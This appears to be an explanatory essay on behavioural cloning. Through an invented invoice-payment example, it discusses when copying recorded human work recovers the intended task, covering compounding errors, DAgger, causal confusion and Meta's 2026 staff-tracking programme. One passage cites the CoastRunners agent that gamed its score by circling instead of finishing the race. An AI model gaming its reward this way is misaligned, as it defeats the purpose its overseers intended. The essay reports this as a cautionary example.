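# When copying recorded human work captures the intended task, and when it fails

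## What a trace records and what the overseer may have wanted

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a skill from recordings of someone using it. It is appealing because many tasks are easier to show than to write down. An experienced driver may be unable to list the rules she follows in traffic, and much office work is the same. Engineers therefore record a person at work, train a system to act the same way, and let it take over. They assume that the recordings contain enough information to determine what the person wanted done. Whether they do depends partly on the recordings and partly on what "wanted" means.

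The overseer is the person whose wishes determine what counts as doing the task acceptably. The demonstrator is the person whose work the engineers record. The overseer is often also the demonstrator, but sometimes chooses someone else, such as a skilled employee. Each recording is a trace, a step-by-step record of what was observable and what the demonstrator did. The intended task is what the overseer wanted done, as distinct from the actions in the trace.

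### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to automate paying its suppliers. The finance manager is the overseer. She picks an experienced clerk as the demonstrator and records his screen, mouse and keyboard while he works through 1,000 invoices. He approves 950 for payment and holds back 50.

In 100 of the 1,000 cases, the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier's file. The supplier may have switched banks, or a thief may have copied a real supplier's invoice and put his own account number on it. The clerk phones the supplier in each of these cases before he decides, and some of the invoices he holds back are among these 100. He places the call by clicking a number in the accounts program, so the recording contains the click and the length of the call but none of the conversation.

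### From traces to a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns to each observation an action, or a probability for each possible action. An observation can be a single screen or the last several screens together. The notation π(a | o) means the probability that policy π assigns to action a when the observation is o.

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to get a policy out of traces. It uses supervised learning, in which a system sees many examples with the right answer attached and adjusts itself until it predicts the answers well. Here each example is an observation, and the "right answer" is whatever the demonstrator did next. Training looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

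Σ log π(a | o), taken over all recorded pairs (o, a)

Training maximizes the sum, over every recorded step, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. The logarithm is used for convenience, since multiplying the probabilities would give the probability of the demonstrator's whole series of actions, and the sum of the logarithms has its maximum at the same place. A recorded action to which the policy gave probability 1 contributes 0 to the sum, one at probability 0.5 contributes about −0.7, and one at 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so the sum falls sharply when the policy is confident that the demonstrator would do something else. The resulting policy is called a clone.

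The sum measures only how well a policy agrees with the clerk. If we count just the final decisions, a policy that ignores the invoice and always gives probability 0.95 to approval and 0.05 to holding has a total of 950 × log 0.95 + 50 × log 0.05, or roughly −199. A policy that gives 0.99 to the clerk's actual decision every time has a total of about −10. Training will favour the second policy, provided that the screen contains whatever separates the held invoices from the approved ones. But a held invoice for £50 carries the same weight in the sum as one for £500,000, and no term depends on whose account received the money.

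### Four meanings of "what was wanted"

Suppose one of the 1,000 invoices is from a cleaning firm, for £8,400, and has a new account number on it. The clerk leaves it until the day before payment is due, then opens the supplier's file, clicks the phone number already stored there, talks for four minutes and approves the payment. What did the manager want from a system trained on this trace?

The overseer may have wanted the clone to repeat the recorded actions. In that case, a good clone opens the file, dials the stored number, stays on the line for about four minutes and approves the invoice, even if nobody picks up. That is a silly standard for paying invoices, but a sensible one for some other tasks, such as teaching a system which keys open a menu.

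More plausibly, she wanted the same result, with £8,400 reaching an account belonging to the cleaning firm. The system can then succeed through actions the clerk never took, such as writing to a known contact at the firm instead of telephoning, but it fails if it repeats his exact actions and the money goes to a thief.

The company's purpose behind this result is to pay what it owes, once, and to keep its cash until then. If the cleaning firm sent the same bill again by mistake and confirmed the new account number when asked, paying it would repeat the earlier result exactly but defeat that purpose. The trace of the first payment contains no evidence of what the clerk would have done with the duplicate.

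Finally, what the manager wants now may differ from what she would endorse on reflection. The clerk waited until the last day because that is company practice, and the manager approves of it. She might stop approving if she learned that the cleaning firm borrows money every month to pay its staff while it waits. In that case, a clone that reproduces the delay would be following her current wishes but not the ones she would have if she knew more.

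Philosophers working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals they ought to pursue, have made similar distinctions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These categories do not match the four readings one for one, but they help to define the readings more precisely.

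A system aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do, but it can take the instructions too literally. Gabriel illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got it. He also cites an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled endlessly, scoring points without ever finishing the race. A trace contains no instructions for a clone to take too literally, but the clone can still repeat actions that no longer serve a purpose, as in the four-minute call that nobody answers. A system aligned with intentions does what the person means it to do, which covers the result and usually the purpose too.

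Revealed preferences are the category closest to cloning, because both start from behaviour. The table of alignment goals in *Position* (2024) defines the aim as an agent that "does what my behaviour reveals I prefer" and lists its known faults. People have preferences for things that harm them, and preferences about how other people should behave. They also adjust what they want to what they have come to expect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, for example, that a person's click on a link may neither benefit her nor reflect her values.

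Office work has similar faults. The clerk may telephone suppliers only because his program can't check who owns an account. If so, his behaviour shows a preference for telephoning that would vanish with better software. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and that goals are often strategies for pursuing some value, as the telephone call is here.

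Ideal preferences and interests both bear on endorsement after reflection, and they can conflict. Ideal preferences, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls informed preferences, are roughly what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. The manager who learns about the cleaning firm's loans may come to prefer paying early, even though paying late is still better for her company's cash balance. The firm has interests too, and while Gabriel concentrates on cases with one person and one agent, an invoice always involves at least two parties.

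Gabriel argues that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices." He relies on the distinction between facts and values. A record shows what people do, but since people can be mistaken, it does not establish what they ought to do. He adds that learning from examples only shifts the moral question to whose conduct should provide them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) extends the worry to instructions and intentions, which, like preferences, can be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

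This argument is strongest where the aim is to give an AI system moral principles that a whole society can accept. For paying invoices, the manager's wishes are the standard by definition, so if she is content with late payment, then late payment is part of the intended task, even if there are moral objections to it. Two parts of the argument still apply. The manager had to choose which clerk to record, a choice that no recording could settle. The clerk's conduct can also depart from her wishes, through error or habit or because he never heard what they were. Traces are therefore evidence about the intended task, not its definition. For most office work, the intended task is to produce a particular result, and the purpose of the work decides the cases that nobody foresaw. Cloning uses the evidence by reproducing the actions. The main alternative, goal inference, estimates the goal that explains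 the traces and then acts on that goal.

### Two tests of a clone

Engineers can check a clone in two ways, and the answers can differ widely.

Held-out error measures how badly a clone predicts the demonstrator's actions on traces that the engineers kept out of training. In the invoice case, they might train on 800 traces and reserve 200. For each step in the reserved traces, they show the clone the screen the clerk saw and compare its prediction with what he did. A wrong prediction at the seventh step doesn't affect the eighth, because they then show the clone the screen that the clerk reached by acting correctly. Every prediction therefore starts from a situation that a competent person produced.

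Closed-loop success is how well the clone does the task when its own actions, including its mistakes, determine what it sees next. Suppose an invoice takes 40 steps and the clone chooses wrongly at 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the probability of completing an invoice without one is 0.99^40, or about 67%. A held-out error of 1% is therefore compatible with errors in a third of all invoices. The true failure rate could be lower, since some errors are harmless, or higher, since an error can take the clone somewhere the traces don't cover. For example, a wrong click might open a refund form, and if the clerk never opened one in any of the 1,000 traces, training has done little to determine what the clone does there.

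This problem is called covariate shift, where "covariate" means an input variable: the situations the clone meets when it acts differ from those in the traces. Held-out error is an average over situations that the clerk's actions produced, while closed-loop success depends on the situations that the clone's actions produce. The shift can come from the clone's own mistakes or from changes in the world. For example, the software company may redesign the accounts program, or thieves may discover that the system approves any invoice after a four-minute call and start answering the phone themselves.

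A clone can also fail despite a low held-out error when there is no shift. A clone that approves everything and never telephones anyone agrees with the clerk on 95% of the decisions and on 90% of the choices about whether to call, but it pays every forged invoice. Its few errors fall on the cases for which the company employs a clerk.

The two tests can also diverge in the opposite direction. A clone that reliably verified new bank details by writing to a known contact would differ from the clerk in all 100 cases where he telephoned. Its held-out error would be high, but the money would still reach the right accounts.

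Held-out error tests only whether the clone's actions match the demonstrator's. To measure closed-loop success, someone must first choose a standard of success. If the manager cares about the result, she must find out who received each payment, which may take weeks. Held-out error is available the same afternoon, so it is tempting to rely on it. But concluding from a good score on held-out traces that the task was done as the overseer wished requires five further premises.

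### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Large companies have begun to deliberately collect traces of office work. In April 2026 Meta told employees that it was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on US staff computers. The tool captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional screenshots, as Reuters reported in a story carried by iTnews, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. According to an internal memo, the purpose was to improve Meta's models where they struggle to use computers as people do, such as when choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

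For that purpose the same-actions reading is about right, because someone who wants a system to operate a dropdown menu wants it to do roughly what people do with dropdown menus. Meta's broader ambition is more demanding. iTnews reports that in a separate memo the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Work in that sense means results and purposes, and clicks and keystrokes are weaker evidence of those. Also, if the snapshots are the only record of what was on the screen, many of the recorded actions have no matching observation, and a clone would have to learn those actions without the situations that prompted them.

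Staff objected to the programme, mostly on grounds of privacy. Bosworth at first ruled out any opt-out on work laptops, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. On June 2 Meta partly relented, with a memo that let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta scales back internal mouse-tracking tech plan, citing staff concerns* (2026). The concession was reasonable, but it makes the traces less useful for training a clone, because employees are most likely to pause the tool while they handle sensitive material. The traces will therefore contain few examples of such work, and a clone that later took it on would face covariate shift from the start.

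Paul and Singh, in *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues*, reported that Meta said on June 22 it would halt the whole programme while it investigated a security problem in which, according to internal documents, all Meta staff could access sensitive data from the programme, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, writes that Meta had not cancelled it permanently and had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the traces it had collected.

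## Conditions under which cloning recovers the intended task

A clone that predicts the clerk well on held-out traces will also pay invoices as the manager wishes, provided that five premises are true:

1. The demonstrator's actions achieve what the overseer wants.
2. The clone's inputs contain everything the demonstrator acted on.
3. The model can represent the demonstrator's rule. In other words, some setting of the numbers that training adjusts would make it act as he does.
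4. The traces single out that rule among the rules that predict them equally well.
5. The clone's remaining errors do not lead it where no demonstration helps.

If the inputs contain everything the clerk acted on, some rule maps those inputs to his actions. If the model can represent that rule and the traces distinguish it from other rules, training on enough traces will bring the model close to it. The clone will still make some errors, but as long as they don't lead it into situations where the traces are useless, it will do roughly what the clerk would have done, which is what the manager wants.

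Some notation helps to separate the parts of this argument. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of letting policy π do the task, where "cost" stands for whatever the overseer wants to avoid, such as money sent to a thief. Then

J(clone) = J(demonstrator) + [J(clone) − J(demonstrator)]

The premise about the demonstrator's actions keeps J(demonstrator) low, and the other four keep the difference in brackets small. We can bound that difference without knowing the cost, as long as the cost stays within fixed limits. The bound therefore covers the cost the manager has in mind but never wrote down, so cloning can work without anyone stating the intended task. But this guarantees only that the clone will do about as well as the clerk.

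### How each premise can fail

Cloning can fail because it copies mistakes. If the clerk habitually pays duplicate bills without noticing, his actions don't achieve what the manager wants, and a perfect clone will pay duplicates too. Cloning can also fail because the clerk's reasons weren't recorded, so the clone's inputs are incomplete. In the 100 cases with a changed account number, the clerk decides based on a conversation that isn't in the trace, so a clone that works from the trace has to guess.

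A model can also be too simple to learn the rule. For example, a model that gives points to each digit on the screen and adds them up can't learn to phone when two account numbers differ, because no single digit shows whether the numbers match.

Even with a capable model, the traces may fit rules other than the clerk's. Suppose all 1,000 invoices were for less than £50,000. "Phone if the account number has changed" then predicts the traces exactly as well as "phone if the account number has changed and the bill is under £50,000", but a clone that learned the second rule would pay a forged bill for £80,000 without phoning. Causal confusion is a failure of this kind, in which the clone relies on a nuisance variable that happened to correlate with the clerk's action. In the copycat shortcut, that variable is the clerk's previous action.

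Finally, covariate shift can defeat the premise about the clone's remaining errors, as with the wrong click that opens an unfamiliar refund form.

Held-out error detects some failed premises better than others. A clone with missing inputs or too simple a model will often predict the held-out traces badly, so the engineers will notice. But those traces come from the same clerk as the training traces, so they contain the same habits and coincidences, and they never include the situations that a clone's errors produce. A low held-out error is therefore little evidence that the clerk does the right thing, that the clone learned his rule, or that its errors stay small.

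The premises are sufficient for cloning to recover the intended task, but they aren't necessary. If the clerk chooses which invoice to open first by how tired he feels, the trace lacks something he acted on, but the clone still pays the right suppliers.

### How small errors compound

The premise about remaining errors has received the most mathematical attention. The standard result is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who take it from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator gets into. It is therefore the quantity that held-out error estimates. The theorem says that

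J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The proof is short if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Until its first error, the clone is in the same situations the demonstrator would have been in, so the probability that its first error comes at step t is at most the error rate at step t on the demonstrator's traces. Those rates average ε over T steps, so the probability of any error is at most Tε. After the first error, the clone may be in any situation, and ε doesn't measure how it behaves there. In the worst case it loses 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in all. Multiplying this loss by the probability of an error gives the bound T²ε.

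If a clone has a 1% chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing a 100-step task without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If errors can't be undone and every step from the first error onwards is lost, the clone loses about 37 steps on average. (The two figures match only because the number of steps times the error rate happens to be 1.) If each error is corrected immediately, the clone loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. The same held-out error rate is therefore compatible with losing 1% of the task or more than a third of it.

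With these numbers, the bound T²ε is 100, which is uninformative because a 100-step task can't lose more than 100 steps. The bound is more useful for describing how the loss grows with the length of the task. With an error rate of 0.1%, a clone that can't recover from an error loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and about 18.8 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If something corrects each error at once, the loss only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 steps.

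No proof can remove the T² without more assumptions, because in some problems the loss does grow that way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use it is the system's own last prediction. Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a sequence of yes-or-no items in which one mistake flips every later prediction until a second mistake flips them back. For 100 items and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

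### Asking the demonstrator about the clone's own situations

The loss grows so fast because ε describes only the demonstrator's situations. Ross and colleagues also prove what happens if ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into. They need one more quantity, u, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The result is

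J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε

To see why, suppose the demonstrator does the whole task, and the steps are then reassigned to the learner one at a time, starting with the first. Reassigning one more step changes the outcome only if the learner errs at that step, and then it adds at most u. The probabilities of error sum to Tε over the whole task, so the total added is at most uTε.

If the demonstrator could recover from any error within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. If some errors can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Both kinds of error occur in accounts work. A clerk who opens the wrong supplier's file can correct the mistake in a click or two, but a clerk who has paid £8,400 into a thief's account can't get it back by doing the next step well.

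DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an algorithm designed to get a low error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. Engineers first train a clone in the ordinary way, then let it do the task and record the situations it gets into. They ask the demonstrator what he would have done in each one, add his answers to the training data, train a new clone on all the data, and repeat. For example, if the clone opens a refund form by mistake, the clerk marks "cancel" as the right action, and the next clone has an example of how to get out.

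DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the clones has an error rate in its own situations close to ε_N, the average error rate that the best single policy available would have had over all the situations collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, which guarantees steady progress. The guarantee doesn't ensure that ε_N is as small as the held-out error of plain cloning. A clone's stray situations may be harder to learn than the demonstrator's orderly ones, in which case a larger ε cancels part of the improvement from T²ε to uTε.

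In one video game experiment, a person demonstrated how to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly all alike and none included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the plain clone had no example of what to do when pressed against one. The clone often ended up in that position and stayed there. More demonstrations again made no difference. DAgger's clones covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300, and clearly outperformed plain cloning.

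In a handwriting recognition test, the system read each word letter by letter, and its earlier errors could affect later predictions only through its guess at the previous letter. Plain cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. Errors compound little when a clone's past actions have little influence on what it sees next.

These results are good evidence that errors compound, but other factors may also have hurt the clones' performance. The clones in both games were linear models, which add up weighted features of the image, and probably could not have represented the demonstrators' rules. The Mario demonstrator also acted on information that the clone never received. With better models and full inputs, plain cloning might have done much better.

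### Three regimes, and benchmarks that cloning solves

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) divide problems into three regimes, according to whether the model can represent the demonstrator's rule and whether the traces cover the situations the clone will encounter. They assume unlimited data to keep the focus on compounding errors.

In the Easy regime, the model can represent the rule, so more data drives ε towards zero, and T²ε approaches zero with it. The right response is to collect as many traces as possible and train a sufficiently flexible model.

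In the Hard regime, the model can't represent the rule, and the clone reaches some situations that the demonstrator never visits. Some error is therefore permanent, and the traces contain no examples of how to recover from it. In the worst case, a loss on the order of T²ε is unavoidable unless the demonstrator answers further questions, as in DAgger.

The Goldilocks regime lies between them. The model still can't represent the rule, but the demonstrator visits every situation that the clone will visit, if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the clone is in a situation to how often the demonstrator is. The clone's error rate in its own situations is then at most C times its error rate on the traces, and the bound becomes the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. Suppose the clerk has a refund form open at one step in 10,000 and the clone at one step in 500, and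 no other situation has a higher ratio, so C is 20. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u equal to 1, the clone loses at most 2 steps, compared with 10 under the older bound.

In this regime, a method called ALICE can also remove the factor C without asking the demonstrator for anything more, but it needs a simulator of the task. The engineers run the clone in the simulator to see which situations it reaches, then retrain it on the original traces with extra weight on the situations it visits more often than the demonstrator did. The few traces in which the clerk backed out of a refund form would then count for more than the thousands in which he never opened one. The method works only as well as the engineers can estimate the ratio of the clone's visits to the demonstrator's in each situation, and an accurate simulator of an accounts office, including suppliers who answer the phone,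 would be hard to build.

Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on the field's usual benchmarks. This contradicted earlier papers but agreed with their theory, which places those benchmarks in the Easy regime. They trained clones on 25 traces for each of seven simulated control tasks and averaged the scores over seven runs. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the demonstrator and the clone both scored a perfect 500. The clone scored 4,605 against the demonstrator's 4,487 on HalfCheetah, a running task, and 5,349 against 5,496 on the two-legged Walker2d. Its worst result was 3,353 against 4,186 on the four-legged Ant, though scores varied widely from run to run. Spencer and colleagues also used stronger optimization and different models to repeat experiments in which other researchers had reported poor cloning, and the clones did reasonably well.

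These benchmarks do not show that compounding errors are a myth, because they were built in a way that satisfied most of the premises. The demonstrators were AI systems trained by trial and error to earn a known score, and the clones received the full state of the simulation and could represent the demonstrators' rules. A recording of a human clerk offers no such guarantee. The authors reach the same conclusion and ask for benchmarks in which the demonstrator and the clone are different kinds of model. They also argue that failures other researchers attribute to causal confusion are covariate shift made worse by feedback.

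### Whether longer tasks must mean larger losses

A bound of T²ε treats ε as fixed while the task gets longer. But a longer trace also contains more evidence about the demonstrator's rule, at least if he follows the same rule at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training can use this evidence if it minimizes the log-loss, −Σ log π(a | o), but not if it only counts wrong predictions. Log-loss was already the standard choice in practice, and the paper explains why it works.

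Their argument is about whole traces, while the older one was about single steps. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trace is the same whichever of them is performing the task, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The proof therefore doesn't have to account for the difference between the demonstrator's situations and the clone's, which caused all the trouble in the older proof. The clone's shortfall is at most the probability of any disagreement times the most that is at stake in one run of the task. Maximizing the sum of log-probabilities controls this probability directly, because it amounts to finding the policy that makes the whole recorded traces most probable.

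For n traces and a finite collection of |Π| candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward for one run. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 traces and δ at 5%, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether an invoice takes 40 steps or 4,000. With 10,000 traces it is at most 1.4%. Real neural networks correspond to far larger collections of policies, so these numbers illustrate the formula and don't predict anything about a real clone. The shortfall is also an average over invoices. If each invoice counts as 1 when the clone handles it properly and 0 otherwise, 14% leaves room for a clone that mishandles every invoice the clerk held back, since those are only 5% of the total.

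This result assumes that the collection of policies contains the demonstrator's rule, that the total reward has a fixed range R, and that the policy shares its parameters across steps. If every step can earn or lose reward, R grows in proportion to the length of the task, and so does the bound. If each step also has its own parameters, what the model learns at step 10 doesn't help it at step 50, and the bound again grows with T².

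Demonstrators are harder to copy when their behaviour varies, as when a clerk opens the supplier's file sometimes before checking the amount and sometimes afterwards, for no particular reason. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall then in general shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of traces, so halving it takes four times as many traces. If every step counts towards the reward, the number of traces needed for a given accuracy can again grow with the square of the task's length.

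Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, no method that asks the demonstrator further questions can beat log-loss cloning on every problem of this type. This is compatible with the case for DAgger because the two results cover different conditions. DAgger can still help when each step has its own policy, and Foster and colleagues caution that their result may not account for practical difficulties such as a model that can't represent the demonstrator. The linear models in the kart and Mario experiments probably had this problem. In Foster and colleagues' own tests on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, where the demonstrators were again trained AI systems, the clone's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

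### Models that cannot represent the demonstrator

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the model being able to represent the demonstrator's rule, both for cloning in general and for language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. This is behavioural cloning with human writers as demonstrators and tokens as actions.

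The squared Hellinger distance measures how far a policy is from the demonstrator. It is zero when the two produce the same traces with the same probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. If the best policy the model could have learned is at distance d, an ideal method would also end up at about d. Log-loss cloning can end up at a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps, H, up to a ceiling. For example, if d is 0.0001 and the task has 100 steps, the clone's distance can be on the order of 0.01. The loss in quality is at most the square root of the distance, so the guaranteed limit on that loss rises from 1% to roughly 10%.

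If a policy gives probability zero to something the demonstrator did even once, the total log-probability of the recorded actions under that policy is minus infinity. Training will then reject the policy, even if it is right about everything else, and may settle on one that is mediocre throughout. Such an action can easily get into a trace, for example when a clerk clicks on the wrong window.

The traces contain enough information to avoid this growth. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator gets within a constant factor of the best available policy at any length. But it requires solving a difficult adversarial optimization problem and is impractical for models of any size. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, as log-loss cloning does, must allow the distance to grow in proportion to H in some problems. Their result also covers the objectives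 that interactive methods use. For a simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. With only two possible tokens, more computation can reduce the growth by any chosen constant factor but can't eliminate it.

A model trained to clone a clerk's work from office traces should be large enough to represent the clerk's rule, and it should receive the information that the rule depends on. A model that receives only the current screen can't represent a rule that refers to something three screens back, no matter how large it is.

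### When actions are continuous

All of these guarantees count an action as either right or wrong. That works for a choice between "approve" and "hold", but not for the angle of a steering wheel, because a clone will practically never reproduce a real number exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show this with a simple estimation problem in which a learner with n examples can come within about 1/n of the correct value but never match it exactly. The error rate ε is then 1, so the bounds guarantee nothing useful.

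A clone's small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, meaning one in which the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially. The proof uses problems in which the system is stable both by itself and under the demonstrator's control, and the demonstrator follows a smooth, fixed rule. Any clone that is also a smooth function of the current state can suffer a loss that grows like 1.05^H over H steps, up to a ceiling. This multiplies a small error by about 130 over 100 steps and by about 17,000 over 200 steps.

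The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own demonstrator. The demonstrators leave identical traces because neither ever strays in the direction in which the machines differ. A small error pushes the clone in that direction. The error would die out in either machine if the clone left the controls alone, but then the clone wouldn't be copying the demonstrator. If it does copy him in the situations the traces cover, no single way of correcting the error will steady both machines, and the clone can't tell from the traces which one it is operating.

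In a simulation of this construction, the clone's error on held-out data fell during training, but it performed worse when controlling the system. Random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy. The problem was designed to produce this sharp conflict between held-out error and closed-loop success. The theorem shows that apparently harmless systems can behave this way, not that most robots or cars do.

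If the system is unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, there are problems where errors grow exponentially for every method that learns from his traces without also experimenting with the system. This includes methods that try to infer his goal. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator can steady the system himself and his traces are spread widely enough around his usual path. The clone can then learn from the traces what to do after a small error.

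Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that robotics engineers were already using. Action chunking means that the policy predicts a sequence of several future actions from one observation and then carries out a number of them without looking again. The authors prove that if the system is stable by itself, fairly short chunks are enough to keep the clone's total error within a constant multiple of its error on the traces, regardless of the length of the task. The reason is that the clone's own reactions to its errors are what make them grow. While it carries out a chunk it doesn't react, and the system's stability has time to shrink the error. Predicting several actions but carrying out only the first one therefore doesn't help. (Chunking also affects how a policy uses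 its own history.)

In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. But according to the same paper, chunking depends on the system being stable without feedback. Robot arms often meet this condition because a separate low-level controller holds them to the commanded position. Office software often doesn't. For example, a clone that types an entire account number without checking the screen will keep typing even if a pop-up window starts receiving the keystrokes.

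When a system is not stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues recommend that engineers collect traces by adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions before the machine carries them out, while recording the actions he intended. The disturbances push the system in the directions in which a clone's errors would grow, so the traces include his recoveries. The engineers should disturb only some of the traces, because otherwise the clone learns to imitate slightly displaced behaviour and keeps an error that better training can't remove. On two simulated running tasks, this procedure did about as well as more elaborate methods, and DAgger sometimes did worse on one of the tasks. The demonstrator also doesn't have to answer repeated rounds of questions about the clone's behaviour.

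The proof requires smooth physical systems in which the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances, so it doesn't cover accounts software, but the idea still partly applies. In a practice copy of the program, the engineers could occasionally open the wrong form while the clerk works and record how he gets back, though this wouldn't teach them how to retrieve a payment already sent to a thief. The manager's 1,000 traces are of ordinary work. If the clerk didn't open a refund form in any of them, she will have to record him again or have him label the clone's mistakes.

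## Causal confusion, or acting on signs that only accompany the right action

Recording the clerk again and saving more of what he sees can make the clone worse at the task. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two identical neural networks learn to drive by copying a person. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. Once A is in control, the light stays off until A brakes, so A has no signal to start braking, even when a pedestrian is in the road.

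The light is a nuisance variable, and A's reliance on it is causal confusion. Only one of the five premises fails here, the premise that the traces single out the driver's rule. "Brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" both fit the traces almost perfectly, and the second is probably easier to learn because a lit bulb varies less in appearance than pedestrians do.

### Why the light predicts braking

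A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In this problem's graph, the previous observation and the previous action together affect everything in the current observation. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is still there, and the brake light is on because the driver was braking a moment ago. Only some parts of the current observation, such as the pedestrian but not the light, have an arrow to the next action. The light still correlates with the next action because the previous step affects both, turning on the light and leaving the car in a situation that calls for more braking. A variable that makes two others correlate in this way is called a confounder.

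Here the conditional probability of an action differs from its interventional probability. The conditional probability, p(a | x), is how often the demonstrator does a when x is observed. The interventional probability, p(a | do(x)), is how often she would do a if someone set x from outside, whatever had been happening before. Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time. In the recordings, p(brake | light on) is close to 100%. If a mechanic rewired the light to flash at random, she would still brake 10% of the time whether it was lit or not, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 10%.

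Training estimates the first probability. A clone that relies on the light needs the second, because its own behaviour determines when the light comes on. Under mild assumptions, de Haan and colleagues prove that a model which predicts the demonstrator correctly under every such intervention must have correctly identified the direct causes of the action.

### A banner in the accounts program

Suppose the accounts program makes the clerk decide twice about each invoice. On the first screen, he approves it or holds it. If he approves it, a "processed" banner appears at the top and stays there. Later that day, on a second screen, he reads the invoice again and clicks "release payment" or "hold". To keep other problems out of the example, suppose the screen also shows everything he bases his decision on, including a note of what the supplier told him on the phone. In the 1,000 traces, he released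 payment on all 950 invoices with the banner and held the 50 without it.

The rule "release payment if the banner is there" correctly predicts the second decision in all 1,000 traces, but the clerk ignores the banner. If someone added it to every invoice, he would still release only 950 of them, so p(release | banner) is 100% and p(release | do(banner)) is 95%. The five-point difference comes entirely from the 50 invoices that it is his job to stop.

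The gap matters when the clone makes a mistake on the first screen. If it wrongly approves 5 of the 50 bad invoices, the banner appears on all five and the clone releases all five payments. A clone that read the invoice again would have a second chance to catch them. Held-out error can't reveal the problem, because the banner never appears on a bad invoice in the held-out traces.

### Clones that can see the demonstrator's last action

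To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were AI systems that had learned the tasks by trial and error. For each task, the researchers trained two clones with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One received the ordinary observation. The other also received the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen in the games. In MountainCar and Hopper, the first clone got random noise in place of the extra number so that both inputs were the same size.

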